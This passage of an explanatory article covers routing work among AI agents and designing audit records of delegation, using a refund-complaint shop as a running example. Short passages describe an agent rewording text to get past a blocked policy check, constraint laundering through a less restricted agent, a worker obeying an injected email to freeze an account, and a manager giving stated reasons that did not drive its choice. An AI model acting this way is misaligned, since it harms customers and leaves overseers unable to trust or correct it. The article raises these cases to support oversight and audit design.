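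The problem was asking which single agent should handle a request. That forces the probabilities to add up to one, so a request that needs two agents either splits the probability between them or goes to the catch-all. Dubois instead asked a separate yes-or-no question about each agent. For the request about price and weather, the probabilities were 0.91 for weather, 0.85 for costs and 0.69 for reservations, and the app could call all three. This worked with Jev but not with Laya, an open model he also tried.

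*Routing with Decision Models, part 3* (2026) reports that calling every agent scoring above a threshold did best in a test of 28 requests, each sent once. LangChain4j, a toolkit for building agents in Java, now includes this method and runs the chosen agents in parallel. The developer still has to set the threshold and decide what happens if no agent reaches it.

A customer who writes to the shop "I was charged twice and I only bought one" may need both billing and fraud, and separate questions could select both. But if the two workers run in parallel, billing may refund the $80 while fraud is still reading the login history. The shop would have to let the workers look things up in parallel and hold back refunds and freezes until all the reports are in.

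### A script the manager writes once

In dynamic workflows, a Claude Code feature that Anthropic released in May 2026, the model plans the route but doesn't direct the work as it runs. Claude writes a short program for the task, and separate software runs the program, which starts the workers and collects their results. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* gives the example of converting Bun, a large programming tool, from one language to another. One workflow in that conversion had hundreds of workers translating files in parallel, with two reviewers for each file.

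Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) gives three reasons for moving the plan out of the conversation. A manager that plans and works in one long conversation may stop early, for example after 35 of 50 items in a security review. It may also favour its own findings, or lose track of a constraint when the software condenses the conversation. However, workflows often use many more tokens.

How much of a run repeats depends on what the user does with its script. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user can open the script, compare it with an earlier run's script, edit it, or save it as a command. At the command line, the user may also be able to read it before it starts, depending on the permission settings. Scripts can't read the clock or draw random numbers, because either could make a relaunched script call different workers.

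| What the user does | Script | Workers' results |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the same task again | Claude writes a new one | New |
| Runs a saved command | The same | New |
| Relaunches a stopped run without editing it | The same | Saved results until the first worker that failed or has a different brief, then new ones |

So only the script is fixed, and two requests for the same task may produce different scripts. Qi and colleagues would object to this because, they argue, a plan written by a model is still sampled, and software will carry out a bad plan faithfully. A relaunched run mostly returns stored answers, so it is not proof that the workers behave consistently. If a script starts workers A, B, C and D and B fails, the software reuses A's result and runs the other three again, even if C and D had finished.

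A saved script may leave the choice of worker open as well. In one pattern that Anthropic recommends, an agent first classifies the task, and the classification determines which workers receive it. A refund script built this way could send the same complaint to billing on Monday and to fraud on Tuesday, even if the script hadn't changed. The workers also run on whichever model the user's session is using, unless the script or another setting names one.

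Failures can matter more than sampling. When one of several parallel workers fails permanently, the run continues with an empty result, and Anthropic's sample script then drops the empty results. If the shop copied that script, the result of a crashed fraud check would be missing from the list, and the billing worker might pay the refund anyway. A stalled worker restarts with the same brief and no memory of the first attempt, but its changes to files remain. A billing worker that stalled just after paying the $80 refund could pay it again. The shop would need code that stops when a check is missing and refuses a second refund for the same charge.

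### Advice based on past runs

Arya and Jain (2026), in *Partial Routing*, leave the manager in charge and tell it which parts of a job to give away. Their manager is an expensive model with one cheaper worker. Both models first do the same practice tasks alone. Another model then sorts the steps into recurring subtasks, such as setting up a database or testing, and scores how well each model did them. Each subtask gets a value

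D = δ × saving − (1 − δ) × risk

where the saving is the share of the cost that the worker would avoid, and the risk is halfway between its average and its worst loss of quality. The developer sets δ between 0 and 1 to say how much savings matter. The manager's instructions label the subtask "delegate" if D is at least 0.15, "keep" if it is −0.15 or lower, and "conditional" in between, which leaves the decision to the manager. Planning and finishing always stay with the manager.

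For writing the server side of a web application, the saving was 0.77 and the risk was 0.34. D is therefore −0.23 when δ is 0.10 (keep), 0.10 when δ is 0.40 (conditional) and 0.49 when δ is 0.75 (delegate).

Arya and Jain tested the labels on ten web applications from the ViBench benchmark, three times each, and on 23 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, twice each.

| Setup | ViBench score | Cost per application | Terminal-Bench tasks passed | Cost per task |
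|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | 70.2 | $0.83 | 54.3% | $1.17 |
| Worker, no labels | 75.6 | $0.59 | 54.3% | $1.07 |
| Labels, δ = 0.10 | 65.4 | $0.60 | 54.3% | $0.98 |
| Labels, δ = 0.40 | 72.9 | $0.66 | 54.3% | $1.08 |
| Labels, δ = 0.75 | 78.5 | $0.67 | 60.9% | $1.19 |

The most permissive labels did best on both benchmarks, but the gain on Terminal-Bench was three more passes in 46 runs. Part of that gain may not come from delegation, because a manager with the list of subtasks but no worker passed 58.7% of its runs. Preparing the ViBench labels cost about $30. The median Terminal-Bench task took 69 minutes with delegation at a δ of 0.75, compared with 14 minutes for the manager alone.

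These runs also give a little direct evidence that a manager can route the same task differently from run to run. If the manager had been consistent about whether to call the worker for each ViBench application, the number of runs with a worker would be a multiple of three. It was 10 without labels, 10 at a δ of 0.10, 18 at 0.40 and 19 at 0.75. So in three of the four setups, the manager called the worker for at least one application in some runs but not in others. On Terminal-Bench, the manager called the worker in all 46 runs in three of the setups. In the fourth, with a δ of 0.10, every label was "keep" and the manager never called the worker.

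The "keep" labels thus seem to have worked, at least there. The manager followed the "delegate" labels less reliably. At a δ of 0.75, six of the nine ViBench subtasks had that label, yet in 11 of the 30 runs the manager did everything itself. Arya and Jain didn't check systematically whether the manager followed the labels. At the same δ, all the labels stayed the same when the judging model rescored the practice runs four times.

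For the shop, the labels might be "delegate" for looking up payments, "conditional" for reading login histories and "keep" for deciding on a freeze. The labels would depend heavily on which practice complaints the shop used. If one complaint in five involves fraud, five practice complaints chosen at random would include no fraud about a third of the time, and the shop would then have no measurement of how well its fraud worker handles a stolen card.

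### Repeatable or adaptable?

A fixed route works well when the developer has foreseen the case. Suppose the code handles 99% of foreseen complaints correctly and none of the unforeseen ones, while a manager handles 90% of both. The code does better until unforeseen complaints make up about 9% of all complaints. If the code can recognise half of the unforeseen ones and pass them to a person who gets them right, the break-even point doubles to about 18%. The shop can estimate these shares from old complaints, though new products and new kinds of fraud will change them.

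The two designs also fail differently. If the code handles a customer's case wrongly, she will get the same wrong answer when she writes again. A manager model may get her case right the second time, but it may also get it wrong for another customer with the same problem. Repeated errors are easier to find and fix, but until then they harm every customer in the same position.

Anthropic describes a similar trade-off for scripts. A script that has to work for every case tends to be generic, while one that Claude writes for a single task can fit that task closely. Anthropic suggests that users who want more flexibility from a saved script tell Claude to treat it as a template instead of running it exactly as written. Doing so loses some of the repeatability that was a reason for saving the script.

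A developer can also fix only part of the route. The shop could let its manager choose freely but enforce in code that billing can't pay until the fraud worker has reported. If the manager calls each worker at most once, this rule reduces the number of possible routes from sixteen to nine. Those that involve billing fall from eleven to four, and in all four the fraud check comes before billing. Anthropic recommends a similar restriction for sorting support requests, in which agents that read messages from the public can't take high-privilege actions themselves. The manager could still send a simple question to the wrong worker, but that mistake would delay the customer's answer without losing the shop any money.

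## Audit designs: what a record of delegation must contain

Even if code stops the billing worker from paying before the fraud check, the manager still makes choices that somebody may have to explain later. Suppose the fraud worker freezes the account of the customer with the two $80 charges, and she demands to know why. The only relevant line in the shop's log records that the fraud worker called the account service at 14:05 and froze account 9917. An auditor can learn from this line which worker acted, but not who gave it the job, what the brief contained, or why the manager called fraud instead of billing.

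*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure in a longer chain. Agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log contains B's call, but not A's request or the fact that the system chose the add-on at runtime.

An auditor who investigates the freeze has four questions, and each needs its own evidence.

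| Question | Evidence the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| What happened? | Every action in order, with its inputs and results, including failed and blocked attempts |
| Who authorised it? | The people and agents behind the action, and what each had the power to allow |
| Why this worker? | Everything the manager had in its context when it chose, including the other workers on offer |
| Would it happen again? | Repeated choices from the same starting point |

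### What happened

A log can include an action but omit the details needed to reconstruct it. Nian and colleagues give the example of a system that logs a database call without the query or the returned data. They therefore measure both the share of relevant actions that appear in the record and the share of necessary fields recorded for each action.

A record must also include the steps around an action. In another example from the paper, an agent sends an email with a person's approval, but the log omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version and that the agent then changed the text. Without those steps, an auditor can't tell whether the run was routine or the agent tried to get around the policy.

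Nian and colleagues allow three verdicts on a rule: the system complied, the system violated it, or the record is insufficient to tell. Suppose the shop requires a person's approval for every freeze. If its log has no field for approvals, nobody can determine from the log whether any freeze complied, no matter how many entries it holds. The researchers prove that this is true of any rule a program can check, whenever a field the rule depends on is missing from all the relevant entries. The shop therefore has to write its rules before it designs its log.

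The auditor also has to trust that nobody has edited the entries. Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries. At the third, each entry includes a short fingerprint of the one before, so a later edit creates a mismatch. Someone who controls the whole log could still recompute all the fingerprints, so the highest level adds digital signatures that outsiders can check. These protections don't ensure that the software recorded an entry accurately in the first place.

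### Who assigned the work

Nian and colleagues use two measures of how well a system preserves the chain of responsibility behind its actions. Attribution completeness is the share of actions for which an auditor can recover the full chain. Attribution chain depth is the average length of the chains the auditor recovers.

Suppose each action in the shop involves four parties: the head of complaints, the manager, a worker and a tool. The auditor recovers all four for the refund, but only the worker and the tool for the freeze. Completeness is 50% and the average depth is 3. Depth is hard to interpret alone, because a complete chain of three and a longer chain with its start missing can both have a depth of 3. Completeness is more informative, but the auditor must know how long each chain should have been to calculate it.

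The researchers' own work shows that the upper part of the chain is hard to capture. Some of them built Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls, checks them against rules and writes signed records. In their tests, it blocked all 48 attacks they had prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. But its records identify only the agent that made the call, its session and part of the chain above, so they would give an auditor an incomplete answer to the problem of agents A and B. The researchers haven't yet fully audited any deployed system.

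They also tested a way to recover authorship when the logs are gone. Each agent's text contains a hidden statistical signal that an auditor with the right key can detect. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. It would help the shop find out which worker wrote a sentence in the final reply, but it can't recover who gave work to whom, so it wouldn't explain why that worker took part.

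### Who had the authority

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing rules while agents run, attaches six fields to every action. The table shows them applied to the freeze.

| Field | Meaning | Value for the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Call chain | The person at the origin and every agent down to the action | Head of complaints, manager, fraud worker |
| Planner | The agent that selected the action | Fraud worker |
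| Executor | The agent that called the tool | Fraud worker |
| Tool | The tool it called | Account freeze |
| Authority | What everyone in the chain has the power to do | Freeze one account for up to 24 hours |
| Rules checked | Each rule the software applied, with the outcome | "A person approves every freeze": approved |

One agent can plan an action and another carry it out, which affects who is to blame. If the manager's brief was "freeze the account", the manager planned the freeze and the fraud worker only carried it out. If the brief was "check whether anyone else has used the card", the fraud worker both planned the freeze and carried it out.

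Besanson calculates authority as an intersection:

authority at depth k = authority(p₀) ∩ authority(p₁) ∩ … ∩ authority(pₖ)

Here p₀ is the person at the start of the chain and the other p's are the agents further down. If the head of complaints can refund up to $500, the manager up to $200 and the billing worker up to $300, the worker can refund at most $200 on this job. Further delegation can narrow the authority but never widen it. The rule is meant to work together with the inheritance of restrictions, which prevents an agent from getting around a restriction by asking a less restricted agent to act for it. Besanson calls this workaround constraint laundering.

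Under the intersection rule, Besanson's software would stop every refund at a shop that has deliberately given its manager no power over money, because the intersection would be empty. To allow refunds, the shop would have to distinguish the power to pay from the power to let a worker pay. Tomašev and colleagues suggest something similar with meta-permissions, which govern the permissions an agent can grant to others.

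Besanson also requires the records to form a tree, with each worker's full entries attached to the delegation that led to them. A summary such as "fraud worker found a problem" isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether the worker acted on its own judgement.

He wrote a program that compares such records with the system's declared rules. It checks that the software applied every relevant rule, did so at a permitted point and responded as declared, and that the chain of authority isn't empty. The program found no discrepancies in 50 simulated runs of 1,000 purchase orders each, which shows that the simulated system followed its own rules. To measure how well the program detects faulty records, someone would have to corrupt some on purpose and count how many it catches. The simulation didn't involve a manager choosing among workers.

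### One worker, two jobs

A worker may act for several people at once. Suppose the head of complaints asks the manager model to settle a complaint, and the security team asks it to review suspicious logins. The fraud worker reads login records for both jobs within a few minutes, then freezes an account. Each log entry gives the worker, the service and the time, but the log doesn't show which job the freeze was for.

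Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that ordinary logs can't settle such cases. Both work at Splunk, which sells log-analysis software. Standard tracing links each step to the step that caused it, whereas authority comes from a grant (which they call a delegation) that may cover many unconnected steps. They prove that two different assignments of actions to grants can produce exactly the same log. The proof assumes that nothing in the log reveals which grant an action belongs to, so it shows that the ambiguity is possible but not how common it is. A complaint number in each log entry might resolve the ambiguity in the shop.

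Their solution is a gateway, software that every tool call passes through. The gateway, not the agent, attaches the grant's identifier to each action. If the identifier is missing, the gateway writes "unknown" instead of leaving a blank, so an auditor can distinguish a gap in the evidence from an action that needed no grant.

Each grant also includes a link to the grant it came from. If the fraud worker starts another worker to analyse phone locations, the new worker acts under a new grant whose parent is the fraud worker's grant. A search for everything done under the original grant then includes actions taken under all the grants descended from it, even on different systems. Mishra and Sharad call this property closure. An ordinary session number doesn't provide it, because each new worker may start a new session.

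They tested the design mainly on simulated work. When agents often retried failed steps, the actions under one grant were spread over a median of 55 unconnected traces, and grouping the log by trace then recovered a median of only 4% of a grant's actions. Grouping by time recovered a median of 100%, but this measure ignores wrongly included actions, so putting the entire log into one group would also score 100%.

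The gateway's own score is perfect by construction for the actions that pass through it, but only 80% of tool calls in the simulation passed through it. The researchers acknowledge that the design can't record actions that go around the gateway, so the shop would have to block every other way of reaching the account service.

An agent can have the authority to act and still act for a bad reason, so Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping a separate graph of where information came from. Suppose a stranger's email says "please freeze account 9917 at once", and the fraud worker obeys. The chain of authority would look normal, since the worker is authorized to freeze accounts, but the information graph would show that the instruction came from someone with no right to give it.

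### Mandates and responsibility

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) treats a decision by several agents as a graph of smaller decisions. Each agent would record the task it received, the policy it consulted, the limits it checked, its justification for choosing a tool or worker, the subtasks it delegated and its output. Identifiers link each delegation to the one above it. The record must also include the worker's mandate (what it had permission to do) and which agent produced each part of the result.

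Solozobov rates how fully different systems provide six kinds of evidence without extra logging. A system of fixed rules fully provides five of the six, and a manager with workers provides none. This supports putting the riskiest parts of a route in code. He expects his additions to improve four of the six for managers, but only partly. An auditor still couldn't inspect the model's reasoning or find an exact line between cases it treats differently. The ratings are his own judgements, and he says nobody has implemented the additions. The additions also require every agent to cooperate, but a company can't make an outside provider's worker reveal how it reached its answer.

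Tomašev and colleagues propose that if A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B must check C's work and sign a statement about it. A then checks B's own work and checks that B verified C's. B can't excuse a failure by blaming C. In a long chain, an agent might reach a "liability firebreak", where it must either accept responsibility for everything further down or stop and ask the person at the top for new authority.

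This framework has been proposed but not tested. A signature proves that B made the statement, but not that B checked carefully, so A depends on B's ability to find errors. A worker in the shop has no money or legal standing of its own, so the shop would have to name a person responsible for each kind of delegation.

### A record of the refund complaint

Besanson's six fields and the seven that Mishra and Sharad require leave out the other workers on offer, although an auditor can't explain a choice without knowing the alternatives. A fuller record of the delegation that led to the freeze might look like this:

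```
DELEGATION  D-48213-1      run R-48213      parent: none
Time        2 November 2026, 14:03:07

INPUT
Message     "I was charged $80 twice for one order. I only bought
            one. I'm writing from my new phone, so please reply
            by email."
Context     full text given to the manager, stored as C-48213-1

AUTHORITY
Granted by  head of complaints, grant G-12, version 7
Chain       head of complaints > manager > fraud worker
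Allowed     read payments and logins; freeze this account for
            up to 24 hours if a person approves
Forbidden   pay refunds; start other workers

A record of delegation must contain the options the manager was offered, the option it chose, and the reason it gave. For example, a record might show that the manager was offered three workers, listed in the order billing, fraud, and general support, and that it could also answer without a worker. The record would also show that the manager saw version 31 of the worker descriptions. It would then show that the manager chose fraud and gave this reason: "The customer denies a second purchase, so check for misuse before any refund."

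SYSTEM
Manager     exact model version; temperature 1.0; no seed;
            reasoning effort medium; instructions version 18
Worker      exact model version; instructions version 9
Software    version 4.2, with retry and time limits

BRIEF
            "A customer reports two $80 charges for one order
            and denies a second purchase. Check whether anyone
            else has used the card or the account."

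RESULT
14:04:20    worker reports a login from an unknown phone and
            requests a freeze
14:04:50    J. Ortiz approves
14:05:12    account 9917 frozen
14:05:15    worker's final report, stored as F-48213-1
15:10:40    J. Ortiz lifts the freeze; phone belongs to customer
Next        D-48213-2, billing

INTEGRITY   fingerprint of previous record; gateway's signature
```

With this record, an auditor can find the fault by comparing the customer's message with the brief. The customer had mentioned her new phone, but the manager left that out of the brief, so the fraud worker treated a harmless login as suspicious. If the shop had recorded only the workers' actions, the freeze would have looked like the fraud worker's mistake.

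The record should list the workers in the order the manager received them, because models often favour a tool for its position in a list. It should also include the option of calling no worker, since the manager could have chosen it. The settings should be the ones the provider applied, because some services ignore a temperature that a developer sends. The record should also identify the exact version of the model, since the provider may later use the same general name for a newer one.

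Most of these entries should come from the software around the manager. Mishra and Sharad similarly separate facts that their gateway establishes from labels that an agent supplies, which they treat as untrusted hints. In this record, the manager writes only its choice, the brief and the stated reason. The choice and the brief are facts about what it sent, but the reason is a claim about why it made that choice.

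### Why the stated reason may be wrong

The reason in the record is sensible, but it may not be why the manager sent the task to fraud. Solozobov warns that a model can write a justification afterwards and cite a rule that had no effect on its choice. Tomašev and colleagues note that the reasoning a model writes down doesn't always match what happens inside it. A manager that favours a worker because of its position or an attractive description can still produce a good argument for that worker.

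Solozobov proposes backing up a manager's stated reasons with evidence from ordinary software. For example, if the manager's explanation includes checking the order first, the log should contain that lookup. A missing lookup would expose a false claim. But the log can't show whether the lookup influenced the choice, so it doesn't prove the stated reason.

An auditor can learn more by changing one part of the manager's input and repeating the choice. Suppose the manager picks the fraud worker in 15 of 50 runs with the workers listed in the recorded order, and in 40 of 50 when the fraud worker is listed first. Each time it picks that worker, it gives the same reason, that the customer denies making a purchase. Since the complaint is the same in every run, the order of the list explains much of the manager's preference, although the stated reason doesn't mention it. The test shows what tends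 to influence the manager, but it can't prove what caused the choice in the original run.

### What one record can't show

The record would look the same whether the manager picks fraud for this complaint 30% or 99% of the time. The difference matters to the shop because at 99% nearly every customer who sends this message will go through a fraud check, whereas at 30% most will be routed elsewhere and the customer whose account was frozen was unlucky. Solozobov similarly argues that records in general preserve what happened on one occasion but can't guarantee that it would happen again.

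To estimate the probabilities, the shop can give the stored context to the same manager many times and stop each run after the manager chooses but before any worker starts. If the manager chose fraud in 15 of 50 runs, the true rate would be between about 19% and 44%, with 95% confidence. The manager has to reason from the beginning in each run, because its choice depends on that reasoning.

Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose signed receipts meant to allow a different kind of replay. The receipts are for AgentBound, a system that checks each action before an agent carries it out. It checks whether the agent has permission, whether the action fits rules that the owner has signed, and what the action would change on the site where it takes place, then applies the strictest result. For example, if an agent has permission to issue a refund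 of a certain size but the owner's rules require a manager's approval first, the refund needs that approval.

Each receipt ties the action to the exact versions of the permission and the rules. Because fixed rules produced the verdict, an auditor can run the check again later and should get the same result. For the shop, rerunning the check would confirm that the rules allowed the freeze. It wouldn't show whether the manager would call the fraud worker again, because a language model made that choice.

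Replaying the manager's choice works only while the shop can still use the same model, and Han's experiments showed that a provider's updates can change verdicts within months. The shop could therefore repeat the most important choices straight away. For every freeze, it might run the manager's choice ten more times and store the results with the record. Even if all ten answers matched, the manager might still choose differently up to about 26% of the time, but the auditor would have some evidence from the original model. A saved script would help less, because it preserves only the part of the route that is in the code.

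### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Solozobov adds that the logs must support monitoring after the system goes on the market. Companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. As Besanson explains, a person must be able to decide not to use it in a particular case, and to disregard, override or reverse its output.

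The original Act applied these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postpones them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices.

These rules would probably cover a manager that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, but not the shop's manager, because handling refund complaints isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act doesn't specify which fields a delegation record must contain. Solozobov argues that no single agent's log would capture a decision made by several agents.

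Besanson gives an example of how a company might turn Article 14 into code. A purchase order of €50,000 or more stops until a person approves, rejects or changes it. If nobody responds within ten minutes, the software refuses the order. The company chooses both numbers with its lawyers. He stresses that a system can follow such a rule and still break the law, because the company may have misread the obligation.

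US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, in April 2026. Under the new guidance, banks should validate, monitor and document their models in proportion to the risk, but it does not cover generative or agentic AI. It would therefore cover a bank's statistical credit model but not a language model that decides whether to consult the credit model, so the bank would have to set its own standard for recording that decision.

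### Is it worth the cost?

Basic records have added little overhead in tests. Mishra and Sharad's gateway increased the size of a log entry from 341 to 588 bytes and added at most 0.29 milliseconds to 95% of tool calls. Aegis, which also checks rules and signs its records, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes at least a second to respond. Both teams measured their own software on a small scale, and Mishra and Sharad expect more overhead under heavy use. Besanson assumed 21 milliseconds per step in his simulation.

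At 588 bytes an entry and 20 entries a complaint, records of 10,000 complaints would take up about 118 megabytes a month. Storing the full text of every context, brief and report would take more space but would still be cheap. Repeated runs would cost more. Ten extra choices for every complaint would add 100,000 calls to the manager each month. If the shop repeated only the choices that led to a freeze, and there were 200 of them, it would add 2,000 calls.

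Han's Verifiability Gap grows with an agent's authority, so the shop could keep full records of freezes and large refunds, and short entries for routine lookups.

### Private information in the record

The record of the refund complaint contains the customer's words, her payments and her login history. Anyone who can read it learns a great deal about her, so the shop puts her privacy at risk for as long as it keeps the record. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that keeping such records conflicts with laws that require companies to collect as little personal data as possible. They suggest selective recording, redaction, encryption and fingerprints of the data, but they don't establish which would preserve enough evidence for an audit.

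Each method removes something an auditor may need. Mishra and Sharad record who did what to which resource, without storing prompts or documents. That protects the customer better, but an auditor couldn't tell from such a record that the manager had left out her new phone. A fingerprint of her message has the same weakness, because an auditor can use it to prove that a copy is genuine but still needs the copy.

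Tomašev and colleagues suggest using cryptographic proofs to show that a worker carried out a computation correctly, while keeping the data private. These could suit a precise task, such as confirming that two charges have the same order number. They would be much harder to use for judging whether a brief included every relevant fact.

The shop could instead store the full text separately, encrypt it and delete it after a fixed period, while keeping the shorter entries for longer. An auditor would open the text only for a particular complaint, and the shop would log that access too. After deletion, the shop could still establish who authorised the freeze, but it could no longer explain or repeat the manager's choice. The shop should therefore delete the text only after the deadline for customer complaints has passed.

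### Will anyone read it?

Complete records achieve little if nobody reviews them, but a program can do part of the review. It can check every freeze for an approval, a valid grant and a completed fraud report, and alert a person only when something is missing. This is easy for rules with a yes-or-no answer, but a person or another model would have to judge whether a brief left out an important fact.

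People can also receive more requests than they can review properly. In Besanson's simulation, his design sent about 160 requests to a person for every 1,000 purchase orders, which is about 16 hours of work at the six minutes he allows for each request. Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which reviewers see so many alerts that they start approving them without thinking. They recommend letting routine work through and asking for a person's attention only when the stakes or the uncertainty is high.

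A recorded approval doesn't prove that the reviewer paid attention. J. Ortiz approved the freeze 30 seconds after the request, which may have been enough time to read the worker's report but probably not to compare it with the customer's message. Solozobov concedes that no one can tell from records alone whether a review was real or a formality. If the shop treats every approval as proof of careful oversight, Ortiz may take the blame for a fault that began in the manager's brief.

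Random checks would help find problems that no alert covers. A reviewer would have to read about 300 randomly chosen records to be fairly sure of seeing a fault that affects 1% of briefs, and would also have to recognise the fault when it appeared.
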